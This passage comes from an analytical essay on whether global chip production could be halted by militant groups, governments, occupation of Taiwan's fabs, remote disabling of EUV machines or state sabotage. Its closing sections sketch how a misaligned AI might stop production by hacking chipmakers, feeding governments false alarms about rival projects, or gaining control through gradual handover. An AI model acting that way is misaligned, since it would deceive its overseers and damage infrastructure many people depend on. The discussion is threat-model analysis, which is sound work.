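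Branwen also thinks terrorist groups are bad at achieving their aims. They change their positions, refuse compromises and provoke backlashes, and only a few percent of them win. A group trying to slow computing would have particular trouble recruiting, since its only reward would be that chips failed to improve. He adds that, among people estimating how dangerous AI is, those most willing to act violently on their own will tend to be those who overestimate the danger most, a selection effect known as the unilateralist's curse. They are therefore likely to be poor judges of strategy as well.

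Branwen's argument is partly out of date, because it assumed that hardly anyone would care about AI until it had done visible harm, and far more people care now. The low success rate is also less relevant than it looks, because it mostly measures how often groups achieved their political goals, which is harder than causing damage.

His argument from geography has held up better. International groups tend to succeed through local members with local grievances, and allied governments can suppress them in other countries. He thinks such a group could at most affect plants in one country and its neighbours. The industry would then expand its surviving fabs and rebuild elsewhere, so the delay would last years rather than decades. That would still be serious, but it would not permanently keep new chips from a rival.

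### What governments could close by law

Branwen thinks a country or a coalition could succeed where small groups would fail. States have large armed forces, influence abroad and decision-making that works at least some of the time. They also tend to like the existing order, so they might be satisfied if success meant only that nothing changed.

The governments of the countries where these firms are based could stop production without force. The table shows how many of these governments would have to act to end most production at each stage, assuming that an order to a company also binds its plants abroad.

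| Stage | Governments that would have to act | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Machines already in fabs |
| Leading-edge logic | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Mainly China's less advanced fabs |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Chinese production and stocks |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | About a tenth of capacity |

By this count, one government, Taiwan's, could stop most of the world's advanced packaging. That comes closer to the strong form of the argument than any count of plants does. But stopping it would close Taiwan's most important industry and damage economies everywhere, so governments would probably do this only under an agreement like those MIRI and Krueger propose.

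Governments already use the same legal powers in a limited way. ASML (2025) told Dutch television that national authorities decide through export licences which customers may receive critical technology. American pressure has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, according to DutchNews.nl (2026), and the Netherlands tightened controls on ASML's better DUV machines in September 2023.

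Verdict reports that in April 2026 the American government proposed a law that would require allied countries to coordinate with its export restrictions, and that the proposal explicitly mentions ASML's equipment. The Dutch government has answered questions in parliament about a bill of this kind, the MATCH Act, including whether a ban on servicing machines could expose ASML or its suppliers to claims for breach of contract. A servicing ban could do more harm than a sales ban because it might eventually stop machines that Chinese fabs already own.

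These controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether powerful states can deny chipmaking to someone determined to have it. After about seven years without EUV machines, China is well behind but still makes AI chips. Verdict cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese researchers had built a prototype EUV machine under former ASML engineers. The controls have delayed China's chip industry, but they have also given it a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers. The states imposing them did not try to close China's existing fabs, so they are weaker evidence of what those states could do if they tried to.

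### Taking a fab and running it

An army can occupy a factory without being able to make anything in it. Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and Hassan Khan, who has a doctorate in engineering and public policy, made this point about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in a 2022 interview.

Breckenfeld compared Taiwan with Ukraine, whose farmland and natural gas would be valuable even if nobody lived there. Taiwan's value to the chip industry is mostly in its workforce. An occupier would need TSMC's engineers to keep working well for a government they had not chosen, and it would also need foreign suppliers. ASML teams work alongside TSMC's in the fabs, and Breckenfeld did not believe ASML would keep sending engineers to help an occupier. He thought China could destroy Taiwan's chipmaking ability but could not take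 it over.

Khan thought that many Taiwanese would find it hard to leave, so the occupier would keep some of the staff. Foreign specialists could leave more easily and would take their experience to fabs elsewhere, which would slowly help the rest of the world. Khan recalled TSMC's leaders explaining that an engineer flown from Taiwan to solve a problem in Arizona arrives after two days, jet-lagged, and that video calls are a poor substitute. If distance causes this much trouble inside one company in peacetime, an occupier cut off from its suppliers would have far more.

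Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made much the same argument to CNN that summer. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said. According to van Gerven's *TSMC chairman*, Liu argued that the fabs depend on a real-time connection with the outside world for chemicals, materials, spare parts and software diagnosis. What is known about the machines supports him, though he had an obvious interest in discouraging an invasion.

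*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) examines what someone gains by obtaining an EUV machine. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, or about 700,000 including the parts inside its subsystems. Every component has to work while the others produce heat, vibration and contamination, and the machine must stay within its tolerances for months of continuous production. Vibrations from passing traffic can disturb it if engineers have not allowed for them.

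ASML and its suppliers learned to manage this through decades of testing and failure. Many of the procedures are not written down, and no single person knows them all. Gilli and colleagues therefore think that taking a machine apart or hiring some of its engineers can speed up work on particular subsystems, but is not enough to learn how to build and run the whole machine. They point out that China has not matched even the immersion DUV machines of the late 2000s.

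Their main concern is copying a machine, which is harder than operating one. An occupier that kept enough of TSMC's staff might get some lines running, starting with older processes that do not need EUV. If it had its own chip industry, as China does, it could also send its own engineers and some materials. How much it could produce, and for how long, is very uncertain. It seems unlikely to resume making frontier accelerators quickly, because those need the newest processes, foreign memory and the most outside help.

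Seizing the fabs could therefore deny chips to everyone else while giving the occupier almost none. Getting so few chips would be a minor drawback for an actor that only wants to stop others, but a much larger one for a state that wants its own AI chips or an AI that would need new ones.

### Reports that machines can be disabled from afar

ASML and TSMC might also switch their machines off. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that they have ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invades Taiwan. According to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), American officials had privately raised concerns about an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments.

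Bloomberg's report, which the South China Morning Post carried as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, relies on anonymous sources in a position to know. Two people described the American concerns. Two others said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about its ability to disable machines remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and American agencies did not respond.

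A later document makes it more believable that ASML at least closely monitors its machines. In 2026 the Trump administration suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied this and circulated a document in Washington. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and Jacobs reports its main claims in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. According to the document, 314 EUV machines were in use and 26 were out of service, with none in China. ASML said it could automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or loss of connection, and that customers could not move a machine without its help.

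ASML wrote this to defend itself, and some American officials remained sceptical, though they offered no proof that an EUV machine was in China. Being able to tell that a machine has stopped also doesn't mean being able to stop it.

If the 2024 report is right, the length of the disruption would depend partly on whether a disabled machine could be restarted. Chip production might resume fairly soon if ASML could restore the machines after a war, but ASML would have to build replacements for any that were ruined. At 17 machines a quarter, replacing all 314 would take more than four and a half years, and replacing a hundred about a year and a half.

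Disabling the EUV machines would make seizing a plant less attractive, because an invader could not use them, but the rest of the world would also lose the chips they make.

### Do Taiwan's fabs deter an attack or invite one?

Many people hope that China would not invade Taiwan if doing so cut off its own supply of chips from TSMC. *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would halt chip production, says TSMC* (The Edge Markets, 2022) reports an interview in which Liu argued that a halt at TSMC would deprive China of the most advanced components, including some with military uses. He also noted that China accounted for about 10 percent of TSMC's revenue.

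Some American military academics have suggested destroying TSMC if China invaded, so that Taiwan became "unwantable". eeNews Europe's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make TSMC ‘not operable’, says chairman* describes this "broken nest" strategy. It would work only if China's leaders wanted Taiwan largely for its fabs. If their reasons were political, they might invade anyway, and Taiwan would lose its main industry without having deterred them.

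In the same interview, Liu said that if there were a war in Taiwan, chips would probably not be the most important thing to worry about (Taipei Times, 2022). Governments that agreed would not base a decision about war on their supply of processors.

Chips could even give China a reason to invade Taiwan. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's. They say the West has a decisive advantage in AI chips but depends on Taiwan for them, while China spends about as much on its own chip industry each year as the United States committed in the entire CHIPS Act. An invasion could therefore give China the advantage.

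If China's aim were to deny chips to the West, the threat to destroy TSMC would not deter it, because carrying out the threat would achieve that aim. This is a serious weakness in the broken nest strategy. But China would have to care a great deal about its relative position in AI to start a war for that reason. It would also lose TSMC's chips, and a shortage of memory and slow DUV printing limit its own production. Even with the West's supply gone, China would need time to overtake the stock of chips American companies already have.

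China did not invade Taiwan before TSMC was founded in 1987 and has not invaded since TSMC became important, so the historical record does not show whether the fabs make an invasion more or less likely. They probably affect how much each side would lose in a war more than whether one begins.

Hendrycks and colleagues want Western countries to make AI chips at home, with subsidies to cover the extra cost. China would then gain less by cutting off Taiwan, but Taiwan's allies would also lose less and might feel less pressure to defend it. Both effects are small for now because the wafers TSMC makes in the United States still go to Taiwan for packaging.

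### States that sabotage one another's AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* is best known for a different idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no major power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They conclude that other states would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and that this threat should discourage anyone from starting one.

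They describe a ladder of responses that escalates from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider conflict. They consider physical attacks probably unnecessary. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary AI service by mistake.

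This concerns data centres far more than chip plants. The paper mentions chip plants once as a possible target of covert sabotage, and its example of the ladder leaves them out. That choice makes sense, because a state worried about one rival project wants to stop it quickly. Closing a chip plant would leave the rival with all its existing chips and reduce everyone else's supply, possibly including the state's own. Where the paper discusses chip plants at length, it urges countries to build more of them.

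MAIM may not describe how states would really behave. Each government would have to recognise that a rival was close to superintelligence, believe this threatened its survival, and be willing to risk war over it. North Korea built nuclear weapons although several much stronger states opposed it, and a nuclear test is far easier to recognise than a dangerous stage of AI development. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months. States that hesitated to attack a single data centre would presumably hesitate even more to close chip plants that supply the whole world.

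### A misaligned AI as the actor

An AI acting alone would have some of a state's advantages over a small group. It would not lose interest or split into factions as terrorist groups do, and it could work in many places at once. But it would lack the legal authority, army and territory that make states effective here. It would also have to act against companies in several countries at nearly the same time, while depending on data centres that people could shut down.

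The most direct evidence on whether an AI could stop chip production concerns hacking, and it covers only a small part of what the AI would have to do. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated company network. Even a model that took over such a network every time would have shown only that it could break into one imitation company. To stop chip production, it would have to succeed against several real firms with different systems, whose staff would notice and respond. It would then have to use its access to cause a lasting loss of production, although companies can restore their computers. TSMC had a malware incident in 2018, which *Slowing Moore's Law* lists among past disruptions, and it remained the world's leading foundry. A test on a single network can't show how an AI would fare against several companies and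 governments working together over months or years.

The outcomes of attacks on different firms would be correlated, because the same AI would be carrying them out. If the AI had a 50 percent chance of stopping each of the three memory makers and the outcomes were independent, its chance of stopping all three would be one in eight. If one hidden factor, such as the AI's general skill, decided all three outcomes, that chance would be one in two. The real figure is probably somewhere between. These are only the chances of interrupting production, and the AI would also have to prevent repairs.

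#### Acting through a government or company

An AI would have a better chance of seizing or closing the chokepoints if people with legal authority did it on the AI's behalf. Hendrycks and colleagues expect armed forces to bring AI into command systems because it can process information faster than officers. They warn that human approval could become a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept", and they want explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. An AI in such a system might exaggerate a rival project or invent one. If governments already stood ready to sabotage each other, as MAIM describes, a false alarm could do a lot of damage.

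But that damage would fall mainly on data centres, perhaps including the AI's own. To close a whole stage of chip production this way, the AI would usually have to mislead more than one government, and keep them misled while their companies and allies asked why the plants were shut. Packaging is the exception, since Taiwan alone could stop most of it. Even then, Taiwan's leaders would need an extraordinary reason to do so, and other governments would press them to reverse the decision.

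An AI could instead work through a company, most obviously TSMC, whose closure would nearly stop production. TSMC's managers could not close it quietly, because customers would miss their deliveries within weeks, shareholders would lose huge sums, and the government could appoint new managers. An AI that advised chipmakers on investment might have more success discouraging expansion, since firms held back for ordinary commercial reasons in 2023 and 2024. That would slow growth, but existing plants would keep running.

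Running seized plants may be easier for an AI than for an army. The knowledge that Gilli and colleagues describe is spread among thousands of people, and an AI that worked for many departments at once might piece together more of it than any single engineer could. But some of it exists only in the staff's habits and hands-on experience, so the AI would probably still need most of them, and it would need the suppliers' parts too.

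Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways people might lose control of AI: society could gradually hand decisions over to it, someone could deliberately release a dangerous AI, or AI systems that improve one another could accidentally escape supervision. Gradual handover is the most plausible way for an AI to gain control of chip production, since companies and governments would have given it authority over the plants. It might then be able to decide who received new chips, and it would have little reason to close the plants.
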